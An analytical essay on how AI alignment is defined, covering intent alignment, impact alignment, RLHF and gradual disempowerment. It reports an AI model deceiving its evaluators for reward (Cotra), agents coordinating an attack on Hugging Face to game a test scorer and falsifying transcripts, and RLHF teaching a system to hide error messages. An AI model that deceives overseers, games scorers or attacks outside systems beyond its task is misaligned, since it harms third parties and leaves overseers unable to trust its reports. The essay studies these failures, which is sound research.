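# Critiques of defining AI alignment by human intent and human judgement

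## What do the definitions based on intent and on judgement say?

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems act on the goals and values of the people they serve. In their survey *AI Alignment*, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) describe the aim as making systems "behave in line with human intentions and values". They count failures to do so as a major source of risk that can arise even when nobody misuses the technology. Many attempts to define alignment more exactly are based on what people intend or on what they would judge to be good or bad.

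Some critics of that standard point out that intentions are ambiguous and that people disagree about them. Others doubt that people can judge what a capable system produces, or worry that the system may change the judgement meant to keep it in check. These objections support claims of different strength. A definition may be so vague that nobody can tell in a hard case whether a system meets it. It may be incomplete, because a system could meet it and still do serious harm. Or the effort to meet it may itself cause harm. Writers often conflate these claims, though an argument for one seldom establishes another.

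### Trying to do what the operator wants

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano published the narrowest of the well-known definitions in April 2018. Under his definition, an AI system A is aligned with its operator H, the person or group it acts for, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Alignment researchers now usually call this intent alignment.

Christiano meant his definition of alignment as a statement about motive. He compares the system to a human assistant who is doing their best to help. Such an assistant may misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect or misjudge the employer's tastes, and still be aligned. Knowing more would make the assistant more useful without making them more aligned. An aligned assistant might even build an unaligned AI by mistake while trying to build an aligned one, so the definition does not rule out disaster.

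The phrase "what H wants" has two readings, which philosophers call *de re* and *de dicto*, and Christiano uses an example to explain which one he means. A believes that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H really prefers oranges. On the *de re* reading, A is aligned only if it is trying to get the particular thing that H in fact wants. That thing is oranges, so A is not aligned. On the *de dicto* reading, A is aligned if it is trying to get H whatever H wants, even if it is mistaken about what that is. Christiano adopts this reading, so he counts A as aligned. An A with this aim also has a reason to find out more about what H wants. It has to weigh how much the fruit matters to H against how annoying a question would be, and it can misjudge that too and still be aligned.

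Christiano called his own definition "extremely imprecise", partly because of the word "trying". One cannot simply infer a system's motive from the objective that its developers used to train it. Evolution, for example, optimised human beings for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to say that people are trying to maximise it. He thought "what H wants" was even more problematic, and he considered clarifying it part of the alignment problem.

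Christiano deliberately made the definition narrow. He separated the problem of getting a system to try to do the right thing from the problem of working out which thing is right, and at first described many of the problems he had left out as much less urgent. In the discussion that followed, the researcher Rohin Shah defended the split as one between motivation and competence. He argued that a well-motivated system would make mistakes but would be much less likely to cause human extinction. Wei Dai, another participant, found the split useful but objected to the label, because helping people to understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation would now fall under competence, where they would look less important than he thought they were. Christiano then granted that a definition is a bad way to rank research and that he should not have written the remark about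 urgency, but he kept the category. He had therefore largely accepted from the start that intent alignment is incomplete, and the remaining dispute is over whether the omitted problems can safely wait.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) ask how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions", where the "user" corresponds to Christiano's operator. A solution is a policy, a rule that selects the agent's next action based on everything it has seen and done so far, that produces such behaviour. Because this test applies to behaviour, the well-meaning apple buyer, who passes Christiano's test, would have trouble passing it.

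The examples Leike and colleagues give show why their definition needs to refer to intentions. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, once made a winning move that no human would have recommended. Other programs have won high scores by exploiting a bug in their simulator. Both results surprise the people in charge, but the first is brilliant and the second degenerate because only the first does what those people wanted. The paper covers only one agent and one operator, and treats the question of whose preferences should count as outside its scope.

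In *Artificial Intelligence*, the fourth edition of the field's dominant textbook, Russell and Norvig (2020) define the value alignment problem by preferences rather than intentions, as "achieving agreement between our true preferences and the objective we put into the machine". For example, a self-driving car with safety as its strict objective would never leave the garage. The word "true" matters because people can intend something they do not prefer, as King Midas did when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold and regretted it when he touched his food. Since nobody can write down a complete objective in advance, Russell and Norvig propose machines that pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. This uncertainty gives a machine an incentive to act cautiously, ask permission and defer to human control.

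### Doing nothing that people would judge to be bad

Evan Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, calls an agent impact aligned if it "doesn't take actions that we would judge to be bad/problematic/dangerous/catastrophic". Motive is not part of this definition, so a system with good aims that poisoned a reservoir by mistake would not be impact aligned.

Hubinger then defines intent alignment in terms of impact alignment, which makes his version different from Christiano's. He assumes that an agent has a "behavioral objective", roughly the goal that an ideal observer with unlimited data would infer from the agent's conduct. He next imagines an agent that pursues this goal without ever making a mistake. If the flawless agent would be impact aligned, the real one is intent aligned. Real agents do make mistakes, especially in unfamiliar circumstances, so he adds a condition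 called capability robustness. The argument runs as follows:

1. Flawless pursuit of the agent's goal would involve no action that people would judge to be bad (intent alignment).
2. The agent pursues that goal effectively, even in situations unlike those of its training (capability robustness).
3. Therefore the agent's actual conduct involves no action that people would judge to be bad (impact alignment).

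The converse does not hold, because a system with hostile goals that was too weak to do any damage would be impact aligned but not intent aligned.

The step from the premises to the conclusion is not fully secure, because an agent that performs well may still fall slightly short of a harmless ideal, and that shortfall may be catastrophic. A reviewer of Hubinger's post gave the example of an AI researcher who is unwittingly building a dangerous, unaligned AI. The researcher's aims are good, so the fault should lie in capability robustness, but the reviewer could not say in what sense the researcher lacks it. The reviewer also thought it far from clear what it would mean to infer a goal perfectly from behaviour, and wanted the terms made precise in at least a toy mathematical model. The scheme helps identify where things can go wrong, but to prove its conclusion it would need a notion of capability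 robustness strong enough to exclude every catastrophic error.

Hubinger divides the problem further, into outer alignment and objective robustness. A training objective is outer aligned if any model that met it perfectly, with unlimited data, would be intent aligned. Objective robustness concerns whether the goal the model acquires agrees with the training objective. Training a model to maximise the number of paperclips is a failure of outer alignment, since nobody should want that objective met. A model that deceives its trainers in pursuit of some other goal is a failure of objective robustness. Because Hubinger defines outer alignment in terms of intent alignment, and intent alignment in terms of impact alignment, the whole scheme depends on the phrase "we would judge", and any defect in that judgement affects the other terms too.

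### Ratings, and how systems come to exploit them

Developers cannot observe a motive directly, and they cannot wait for the long-run consequences of an answer before they train on it. In practice many of them use ratings, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers gather many such choices and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. It gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*), and the further one answer's score lies above another's, the likelier it is that a person would prefer it. The developers then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they began with. In the notation of Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*,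 slightly simplified, training maximises

average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model),

where KL is a measure of how much the two models' answer probabilities differ and β sets the weight of the penalty. During this last stage the reward model does the scoring in place of the person. The evaluator, whose verdict measures success, may thus be a human being or a learned imitation of one. Leike and colleagues built their research programme on the same arrangement. They hoped that a reward model could learn what the operator intends, including things that the operator could never spell out.

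Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way that the designers did not intend. Wang and colleagues write *r\** for the true objective, which is what the developers want, r̃ for the proxy, which is the score used in training, and Δ = *r\** − r̃ for the gap between them. Hacking occurs when training shifts a model towards outputs that maximise r̃ while *r\** gets worse. Early in training the two tend to rise together. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the score is least reliable. If a reward model cannot distinguish a valid proof from a fabricated argument, both may get the same score, and the fabrication can be easier to produce. Known results include needless length, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or of their interests) and, in systems that write software,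 tampering with the tests. Nobody can observe *r\**, but the concept of hacking depends on it, because if only the score mattered, a high score obtained by any means would be a success.

Ajeya Cotra (2022) describes a more alarming outcome in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. She imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model, Alex, on human feedback across many kinds of task until it can do scientific research by itself. She assumes that the company races ahead, that the training method works at that scale, and that Magma takes only basic safety measures. She warns that the story is simpler and faster than the future she expects.

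Cotra argues that by the end of training, Alex understands in detail how people train it and the psychology of its evaluators. The evaluators make systematic errors, so misleading them sometimes earns more reward than honesty. She gives the example of the Catholic Church training such a model in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably score better by lying about it. Because training strengthens whatever earns reward, she concludes that "Alex will knowingly violate human intent in order to increase reward", which she calls playing the training game.

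She thought the obvious fixes would not remove the incentive to deceive. If Magma hired more thoughtful evaluators, Alex could still gain by exploiting the errors they made. Honesty could do as well as deceit only if training never included a situation in which Alex could see that deceit was to its advantage. Some people had suggested to her that honesty might be an especially simple or natural strategy, so training would tend to find it first. She did not find their arguments compelling, and thought it risky to bet that training would fail in exactly the way that suited its designers. Her argument is reasoning about an imaginary system and needs evidence from real ones.

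*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023), a summary of one influential line of criticism, quotes Cotra's words "violate human intent in order to increase reward" beside Hubinger's definition, as a representative statement of what makes an AI misaligned. But Cotra was explaining how one training method could lead to harm, not defining misalignment. As a definition, the phrase would be too narrow. It would exclude a system that defied its operator for any reason other than reward, and Cotra herself argues that Alex would probably try to seize control even if it had some other motive.

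### Three measures and one kind of yardstick

An AI system's motive, the judged consequences of its actions and the rating it receives often agree, so they are easy to confuse. Suppose a company asks an AI system to check a contract that contains one ruinous clause.

| What the system does | Motive | Consequence, as people would judge it once they knew | Rating at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches in good faith and misses the clause | Good | Bad | High, because the evaluator misses it too |
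| Finds the clause and hides it, because good news scores well | Bad | Bad | High |
| Reports the clause to an evaluator who wrongly thinks it harmless | Good | Good | Low |

Christiano's definition distinguishes the honest failure from the concealment, while impact alignment counts both as misaligned. RLHF rewards both and penalises the accurate report. Evidence against one measure is therefore not automatically evidence against the others. For example, an experiment in which evaluators prefer flattering answers to true ones shows that their ratings are an unreliable guide to quality, but it doesn't show whether a system that was really trying to do what its operator wants would flatter anyone.

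The measures all take their authority from human verdicts, most clearly in the case of ratings and impact alignment. The connection is looser for motive, since what H wants is not itself a verdict on anything the system has produced. But to find out whether the system has understood H correctly, someone has to ask H or study H's choices, and the same is true of Russell and Norvig's "true preferences". *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* is therefore fair to generalise that intention, evaluation or judgement is usually central to definitions of alignment, though it passes over the differences between them. *Position* (2024), a conference paper that develops the same criticism, merges them further by describing aligned systems as ones that do not deceive and whose actions people "might judge as consistent with their intentions and goals". That wording suits the critics' main objection,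 that a system can change the standard by influencing the people who judge it.

Recent work on training relies on the same standard. Wang and colleagues cover RLHF and newer methods in which another AI model rates the outputs or an automatic checker runs the code or marks the mathematics. They describe all of these as training against signals that "imperfectly approximate true human intent" and call the resulting shortfall a misalignment gap. The newer methods may not involve a person rating the outputs, but researchers still decide whether the result is misaligned by asking what people intended.

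## Whose intention counts, and when is it fixed?

Some objections to defining alignment by intent or judgement would hold even if AI systems never influenced anyone's opinions. People often want several conflicting things, and they may decide what they intended only after they see the result. An operator's wishes can also be clear and still be bad for everyone else.

### Five things a system could be aligned with

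Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as possible targets of alignment, and finds a fault in each. A single request can show how much these targets differ. Suppose a man has credit-card debts, gambles every weekend and owes child support to his former wife. He gives an AI system access to his bank accounts and tells it, "Clear my debts as fast as you can."

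A system that followed this instruction literally might sell the car he needs for work. Gabriel gives a real example of such literalism from CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Researchers trained an agent to maximise its score, and it scored highly by going round in circles without finishing the race.

A system aligned with the man's intention would understand that he wants to keep his car and his job. He mentioned neither, so the system would need to know a lot about how people live and what they usually mean. Gabriel thinks that researchers are right to work on this gap between instruction and intention, but that closing it would not be enough. Intentions can be irrational, misinformed or harmful. This man, for example, may intend to clear his debts with one enormous bet. Intentions are also incomplete, since a system that works much faster than a person will face choices about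 which its operator has formed no intention.

The system could instead infer the man's preferences from his behaviour. His bank records suggest that he prefers gambling to repaying his debts, so a system that served these revealed preferences would set money aside for his weekend gambling. The inference is unreliable, because many sets of goals would explain the same behaviour, and the system can learn little from ordinary behaviour about what he would want in an emergency. Gabriel also asks why a person's past choices should guide the system at all. People choose things that harm them, sometimes because of addiction. Some want to hurt other people or restrict how others live. Those who have had few opportunities often learn to want less than they are entitled to.

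Gabriel therefore considers informed preferences, the ones the man would have if he were rational and knew the relevant facts. If he understood the odds, he might want the system to block his betting account. Some proposed repairs to the definitions of alignment develop this idea. But better information might not change what a person ultimately wants. A fully informed man who resented his former wife might still want to pay her nothing.

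If the system served the man's interests, it would do what was objectively good for him. It might repay the debts more slowly so that he could afford to see a dentist. Gabriel thinks that people largely agree about the main elements of well-being, such as health, security and relationships. But it might also be in the man's interest to stop paying child support, if he could get away with it. A system aligned with values would do what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it, which might mean paying the man's former wife first. Someone would then have to choose the values, which is why Gabriel ends by looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair.

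Christiano's definition, read *de dicto*, allows for some of this ambiguity, because a system can be aligned before it knows what the man wants, and it can ask about the car. Grietzer (2024), in an essay for the AI Objectives Institute, makes a similar point about people, who can be caring and helpful to their friends without fully knowing what those friends care about.

But asking does not help when the man's answers conflict. On Monday he is glad that the system has locked his betting account, and on Saturday he demands that it unlock the account. One system might give more weight to his present demand and another to his calmer wishes. Both would be trying to do what he wants, but they would do opposite things. The definition is therefore vague when a person's wants conflict, though it is still clear in many other cases. If the system secretly sent the man's savings to its developers, it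 would fail on all five of Gabriel's targets, so we could call it misaligned without choosing between them.

### Intentions supplied afterwards

Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* that nobody can observe an intention directly, and that the word can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the person would have endorsed. If people can choose among these after something has gone wrong, they can describe almost any harm as "unintended". Misalignment then becomes a catch-all explanation for failure, and no evidence could show that a system had caused harm despite being aligned.

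Großmann gives the example of an AI system that invents the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's large language models, in the year 2000. Judged by the intentions and knowledge of that time, the system might reasonably count as aligned. But if Transformers later contribute to severe harm and the standard is eventual consequences, the system turns out to have been misaligned, although nothing about it has changed. Großmann prefers the approach of negligence law, which assesses conduct by what was knowable at the time. He wants people to fix the target in advance and test the system against it.

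This objection is much weaker against Christiano's definition than against Hubinger's. Christiano's definition depends on what the system was trying to do when it acted, so later harm cannot change whether the system was aligned, though it may prompt people to look for evidence they had missed. Hubinger's definition of impact alignment depends on what "we would judge" to be bad, and he does not specify when we would judge it.

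A defender of impact alignment could reply that people in 2000 may not have known whether the invention was harmful, even though there was a right answer. This reply deals with ignorance, but not with Großmann's further point that the time horizon is unclear. An invention might do great harm in its tenth year and even greater good in its fiftieth, and the definition doesn't specify when to add up the results.

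In another of Großmann's examples, an AI system helps a pharmaceutical company improve a protein interaction for a medicine. Everything known at the time suggests that the work is harmless. Later, a new pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same capability could now help someone do harm. A standard based on consequences would have required the system to know about a pathogen that did not yet exist. Großmann's advance standard avoids this absurdity, but it also excuses any harm that nobody could have foreseen. It need not excuse carelessness, since "knowable" covers what the system could have found out by checking.

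People in the future may also have different values. Großmann notes that views about gender, sexuality and acceptable speech have changed a great deal within a few decades. A later judge may therefore disagree with an earlier one even when both have the same information. Anyone who applies Hubinger's phrase has to decide who the judges are, how much they know and when they judge. The table below applies each option to the Transformer example, assuming that the invention eventually does serious harm.

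| Reading of "we would judge" | Verdict on the system of 2000 | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Now, when the system acts | Harmless | Excuses harm that nobody foresees |
| Later, when the results are in | Bad | Has no closing date, and values may have changed |
| With the information people actually have | Harmless, or no opinion | Most people would not understand the invention |
| With full information about the consequences | Bad, if the harm outweighs the good | Requires forecasts that nobody can make |
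| One person: the operator | Good, if the operator benefits | Ignores other people who suffer the harm |
| Everyone | Divided | Needs a rule for combining conflicting verdicts |

These options combine into eight standards. At one extreme, the operator judges immediately with the information available, and impact alignment amounts to little more than the operator's approval. At the other, everyone judges later with full knowledge, and impact alignment comes close to requiring that the system do nothing that is in fact bad. The choice of standard matters most for moderate or disputed harms. A system visibly about to kill millions of people would fail all eight, and Hubinger was mainly concerned with actions of roughly that kind.

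A rule for combining everyone's verdicts would be hard to find. Großmann cites the AI researcher Peter Eckersley, who used impossibility results from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, to argue that no single objective can satisfy all the reasonable requirements people might place on it.

### Serving one person at the expense of others

An operator may intend to do harm. An AI system that tries its best to help a fraudster deceive pensioners is intent aligned. Gabriel concludes that there may be reasons to limit the role of intentions, however good AI systems become at following them. Großmann mentions a related warning by Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann that the methods developers use to align models can also enable censorship and manipulation.

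This shows that intent alignment is an incomplete account of what people should want from AI. It also gives some support to the stronger claim that pursuing intent alignment can be harmful, because a more obedient system is more useful to a malicious operator. Whether the overall effect would be harmful depends on who the operators are and what laws and other safeguards restrain them.

Harm can also occur when nobody intends it. Großmann observes that many institutions rely on the effort it takes to use them. It was always possible to submit hundreds of comments or applications to a public body, but few people had the time. If an AI system means this takes almost no effort, each user can get exactly the help they wanted while the institution cannot cope.

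Predictive policing software uses crime records to decide where to send officers. When more police are in an area, they observe more crime there, and the software uses these observations to send still more police. Großmann describes research by Ensign and colleagues showing that this can become a runaway process even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go.

Groups of AI agents may behave worse than their members would alone. Großmann reports an experiment by Shen and colleagues with models trained to follow Claude's constitution, a set of principles that Anthropic wrote for its models. Organisations of several agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann acknowledges that neither this nor similar experiments established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned at the start. The results show that good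 behaviour in a single agent may not carry over to a group, but they do not show that fully aligned agents can form a misaligned group.

Researchers who worry about these different harms often use the same word, "alignment", for their goals. Tushita Jha, Rory Svarc and Mateusz Bagiński examine this usage in a 2026 conference paper, *Position*. They ask what has to be aligned and with what, and identify three ideals.

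| Ideal | What has to be aligned | With what |
|---|---|---|
| Task Reliability | Measurable behaviour on particular tasks | The developers' intentions |
| Social Judiciousness | AI systems in realistic use, including their social setting | An external moral or social standard |
| Takeover Avoidance | The outcomes that very capable future systems optimise for | Outcomes that do not involve a takeover |

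Task Reliability refers to intentions but differs from Christiano's intent alignment. It counts a chatbot that confidently invents a fact as misaligned, because the chatbot has failed at its task. Christiano would call the same error a mistake if the chatbot was doing its best. A recommender system that maximises clicks, exactly as its developers wished, meets the standard of Task Reliability but fails Social Judiciousness if it also makes people addicted or more polarised.

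Jha and colleagues argue that work towards one ideal can set back another. Researchers concerned about misinformation want language models to invent fewer facts, but those concerned about a takeover may worry that the same improvements would help a hostile system understand its situation and deceive its overseers. Similarly, developers might train a model until its written reasoning contains nothing objectionable. The model would look better on the task, but the training might only teach it to hide the bad behaviour.

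Jha and colleagues conclude that no single ideal can unify the three, since an intervention can advance one and damage another. This does not follow. A drug may help the heart and harm the liver, but both effects are relevant to the single ideal of health. The conflicts do show that "progress on alignment" may hide harm to one of the ideals. Nobody yet knows how large that harm is, and Jha and colleagues leave it to future research to measure how much reducing a model's invented facts increases the abilities it would need to deceive. They also accept that some measures, such as filtering harmful material out of training data, may serve several ideals at once.

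The ambiguity could have legal consequences. The European Union's AI Act mentions "alignment with human intent" but, as Jha and colleagues point out, does not distinguish between these ideals when it discusses audits. Regulators worried that a system might copy itself without permission could end up with an audit for demographic bias.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) take the problem of collective results further. They argue that humanity could permanently lose control of the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system tries to seize power and each one successfully pursues the goals people have given it.

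Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why existing institutions serve people as well as they do. People influence institutions deliberately, in ways such as voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to work for them, and they think this dependence matters more than people generally recognise. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the United States' gross domestic product, and payments for labour have stayed at around 60% for over a century. Companies need customers, and most customers have money because companies need workers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to carry out an order.

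If AI systems can do nearly all of this work better or more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which rely less on taxing their citizens and can more easily ignore them. An AI-powered state might find it even easier to ignore its citizens, because it could also do without human soldiers.

Competition makes the process difficult to stop. A company that keeps humans in control of its decisions may lose business to one that does not, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. Companies that grow rich from AI can use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion in favour of AI.

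The obvious remedies may also create new dependence. A government could tax the profits of AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then rely on a government that no longer relied on them. Kulveit and colleagues believe people could eventually become unable to meet even their basic needs, which might lead to human extinction. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

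They still use human wants as the standard, defining alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively. They apply this definition to whole societies as well as to AI systems. They disagree with the narrower definitions about what to assess. Suppose a manager asks an AI system to take over her company's accounts, and it does so honestly and well. It has done what she wanted, and few people would judge the action bad. Millions of such actions could each be intent aligned and impact aligned, yet together leave people with little influence over their future.

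In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) doubts that events would unfold this way. He accuses Kulveit and colleagues of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. He argues that feedback in their scenario always makes the problem worse, and that they leave out the conflict and collective action that might slow or reverse it. He compares the public's reaction to a bank run, in which depositors who believe their bank is failing can bring it down even if it was sound. People who expect AI to disempower them may likewise organise against it long before it could.

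Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They expect resistance to become harder as companies and states gain more influence over culture and policy and need people less. Nobody has measured whether resistance or the pressure against it would be stronger. Jedlička's criticism makes the scenario less convincing as a forecast, but it does much less to defend the definitions, which are incomplete if every system could meet them while humanity lost control, even if that outcome is unlikely.

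Another reply is that losing relative power need not make people worse off. European aristocrats became less powerful as a class during the Industrial Revolution, but many still lived comfortably. Retired people today live on savings and pensions, and the law protects their property even though they could not defend it by force. Perhaps humans could live similarly among more powerful AI systems.

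Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might remain rich for some time, but they would still regard losing control over humanity's resources as an enormous loss. They also expect AI to weaken the link between governments and citizens on which legal protection depends. The retirement analogy is least convincing on this point because the officials, judges and police who protect pensioners are people.

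### The case for keeping the definition narrow

A defender of intent alignment can accept much of this criticism, as Christiano largely did from the start. He left out the question of what is worth wanting partly because it would probably require different methods. Treating the two problems separately lets researchers compare their importance and make progress on either without first settling the other.

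Shah's distinction between motivation and competence provides a further argument. The alternative he had in mind, defining the behaviour people want from an AI system and then finding a way to produce it, requires an adequate definition at the start. If a system has good motives, people can improve the definition later with its help. Shah thought such a system would probably realise that it should help people understand their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions in the meantime. Wei Dai replied that people cannot tell which actions are high-impact without knowing what matters to them. Shah was less confident that a well-motivated system could protect people's values from manipulation by others, since this would require great competence and there might be no time to acquire it.

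Another proposal would replace the word "alignment" with two new terms. "Aimability" would mean getting an AI system to do what its creator, owner or user intends, whether that is good or bad. "Goalcraft" would mean working out which goals lead to the best outcomes. The proposal's author compared the two to building a car engine and deciding where to drive. He believed that most technical research on alignment was about aimability, and that people neglected goalcraft partly because they had no word for it. In these terms, the fraudster's loyal assistant is perfectly aimable but has a bad goal.

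However, this separation works best if researchers can develop a way of aiming AI that suits any goal. Gabriel is sceptical of what he calls the "simple thesis", the view that they can solve the technical problem first and load in the values later. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise a numerical reward over time. This resembles utilitarianism, the view that people should bring about as much happiness as possible. It is less clear how to make such an agent respect rights, which rule out certain actions even when those actions would do more good overall. The methods researchers choose may therefore limit which values they can give an AI system.

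Grietzer makes a similar criticism of what he calls "content indifference", arguing that a training method may work well for some goals and badly for others. He adds that the first powerful AI systems will change the economic and political conditions in which people choose the goals of later ones.

Gabriel and Grietzer present these as possibilities, and neither shows that the two problems are the same. Two problems can be different even when the answer to one limits the answers to the other, as the choice of a destination limits which engines could get someone there. Their arguments are a reason to start some of the work on goals before researchers have solved the technical problem, but not a reason to stop using separate names for the two problems.

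In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith proposes a standard that does not require an AI system to share anyone's values. He defines the problem by two goals. The first, Safety, is to avoid a "loss of control" scenario, in which AI systems seek power and humans can no longer stop them. The second, Benefits, is to gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI. People would solve the problem if they built superintelligent agents and could safely draw on the agents' most useful abilities. They could also avoid the problem by never building such agents, or handle it by using them only in restricted ways.

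This standard is less demanding than intent alignment in one way, because a superintelligent system that cared nothing for its operator could still count as a success if people kept it under control and got good work out of it. It is more demanding in another way, because a well-meaning system that accidentally caused a catastrophe would not be a success. Carlsmith does not require a system that people would happily trust with unlimited power. He argues that a solution in his sense would give people safe, superintelligent help with whatever more ambitious goals they have.

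The argument for dealing with the narrow problem first thus depends heavily on this future help. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, companies and governments might have safe and obedient AI systems for years while ordinary people lost influence. Citizens could ask their systems how to reverse the trend, but companies that profited from it could ask how to keep it going. Even if good advice were available, the people with power might not want to follow it.

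### A case that intent alignment catches

An incident in July 2026 shows the effect the narrow definition can have. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Some of them attacked Hugging Face, an outside company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave METR's investigators access to records of the test.

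About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway.

METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside the scope of their assigned tasks. In reasoning quoted by Großmann, one agent called the attack "outside intended scope", then noted that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part, and concluded, "We should continue".

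The objections about ambiguity and hindsight have little force here. OpenAI had neither asked for nor intended the attack, and the agent's reasoning included this fact before the agent proceeded, so nobody had to reconstruct an intention afterwards to fit the consequences. The operator and the victim also wanted the same thing, so there was no need to decide whose intention should count.

As in the contract example, Christiano's definition separates a knowing violation from an honest mistake, and here the difference affects the remedy. If an agent had wrongly believed that OpenAI wanted it to attack Hugging Face, clearer instructions might have prevented the attack. They are less likely to stop an agent that has correctly concluded that its operator does not want something but does it anyway to get a better score.

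In this incident, the agents that recognised the limit and crossed it were already misaligned as individuals, even if they might not have crossed it without their peers. Refusing was possible, since at least one other agent described the activity as malicious and declined to take part. The incident is therefore not a clear example of aligned individuals forming a misaligned group.

The evidence about the agents' motives comes largely from their written reasoning, which may not fully reflect what caused their behaviour. METR's investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. They also found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

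## What if people cannot tell a good output from a bad one?

A definition based on judgement may fail even when an operator's wishes are clear, stable and harmless, because the person judging an output may not know enough to see what is wrong with it. In the contract example, the evaluator gave a high rating to a review that had missed a ruinous clause, because she had missed it too.

### Why ratings reward looking good

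RLHF rewards a system both for doing better work and for doing work that looks better to the evaluator. On easy tasks the difference hardly matters, because giving a correct answer is the best way to convince the evaluator. On hard tasks an honest answer may have to express uncertainty, while a wrong answer can be fluent and confident, so the evaluator may prefer the wrong one.

A system can mislead people without intending to. If its answers vary in tone and evaluators slightly prefer the confident ones, training will make a confident tone more common whether or not the answers are correct.

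Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time would approve it, and what score it gets in training. Most research on reward hacking concerns cases where people can still see the problem. One early summarising program, for instance, learned to write summaries that scored well on an automatic measure but were barely readable. When a system instead exploits the gap between approval and correctness, the people who should reject a bad output approve it. Developers who spot-check a few examples may be fooled in the same way.

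Hiring more raters would remove only some of these errors, because averaging their judgements cancels out independent, random mistakes but not mistakes that nearly everyone makes. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists sources of such systematic error, including limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

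*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what RLHF does when the evaluator's standards are sound but her information is incomplete. For example, an AI system acts on a computer and produces a sequence of events *s*. The evaluator's fixed standard gives the sequence a true value *G*(*s*), but she sees only a log file, which several different sequences could have produced. She judges how likely each of them is and rates the log by their average value, weighted by those probabilities. This average is the apparent value, *A*(*s*).

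When she compares two logs, she is more likely to choose the one with the higher apparent value. With enough comparisons, RLHF therefore learns *A* rather than *G*, and trains the system to maximise *A*. Lang and colleagues define two kinds of error that she can make about a sequence:

overestimation: *E*⁺(*s*) = max(0, *A*(*s*) − *G*(*s*))

underestimation: *E*⁻(*s*) = max(0, *G*(*s*) − *A*(*s*))

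Lang and colleagues then compare the trained system's policy with a reference policy, usually the one that is truly best by the evaluator's own standard. A policy shows **deceptive inflation** if it increases both the average overestimation and the average apparent value. It shows **overjustification** if it reduces both the average underestimation and the average true value, so that the evaluator is better informed but gets a worse result. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard he has worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

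A simplified version of one of their examples, with invented numbers, shows how deceptive inflation arises. A system has to install some software, and each attempt has a 50% chance of success. The evaluator values a success at 10, a failure at −4 if the log contains an error message, and a failure at −6 if the system has hidden the message, because then nobody knows that a repair is needed. Doing nothing is worth 0. Successes always appear in the log. If the log doesn't mention the software at all, she thinks there is a 20% chance that the system hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried. She therefore estimates the value of that outcome at 0.2 × (−6) + 0.8 × 0 = −1.2.

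| Policy | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show any error | ½ × 10 + ½ × (−4) = 3 | 3 |
| Install and hide any error | ½ × 10 + ½ × (−6) = 2 | ½ × 10 + ½ × (−1.2) = 4.4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | −1.2 |

Showing errors is the best policy, but hiding them looks best to the evaluator, so RLHF will train the system to hide them. Compared with showing errors, hiding them raises average overestimation from 0 to 2.4 and apparent value from 3 to 4.4, which is deceptive inflation. The evaluator's preferences have not changed, and she would still rate hiding errors below showing them if she knew about the hidden errors.

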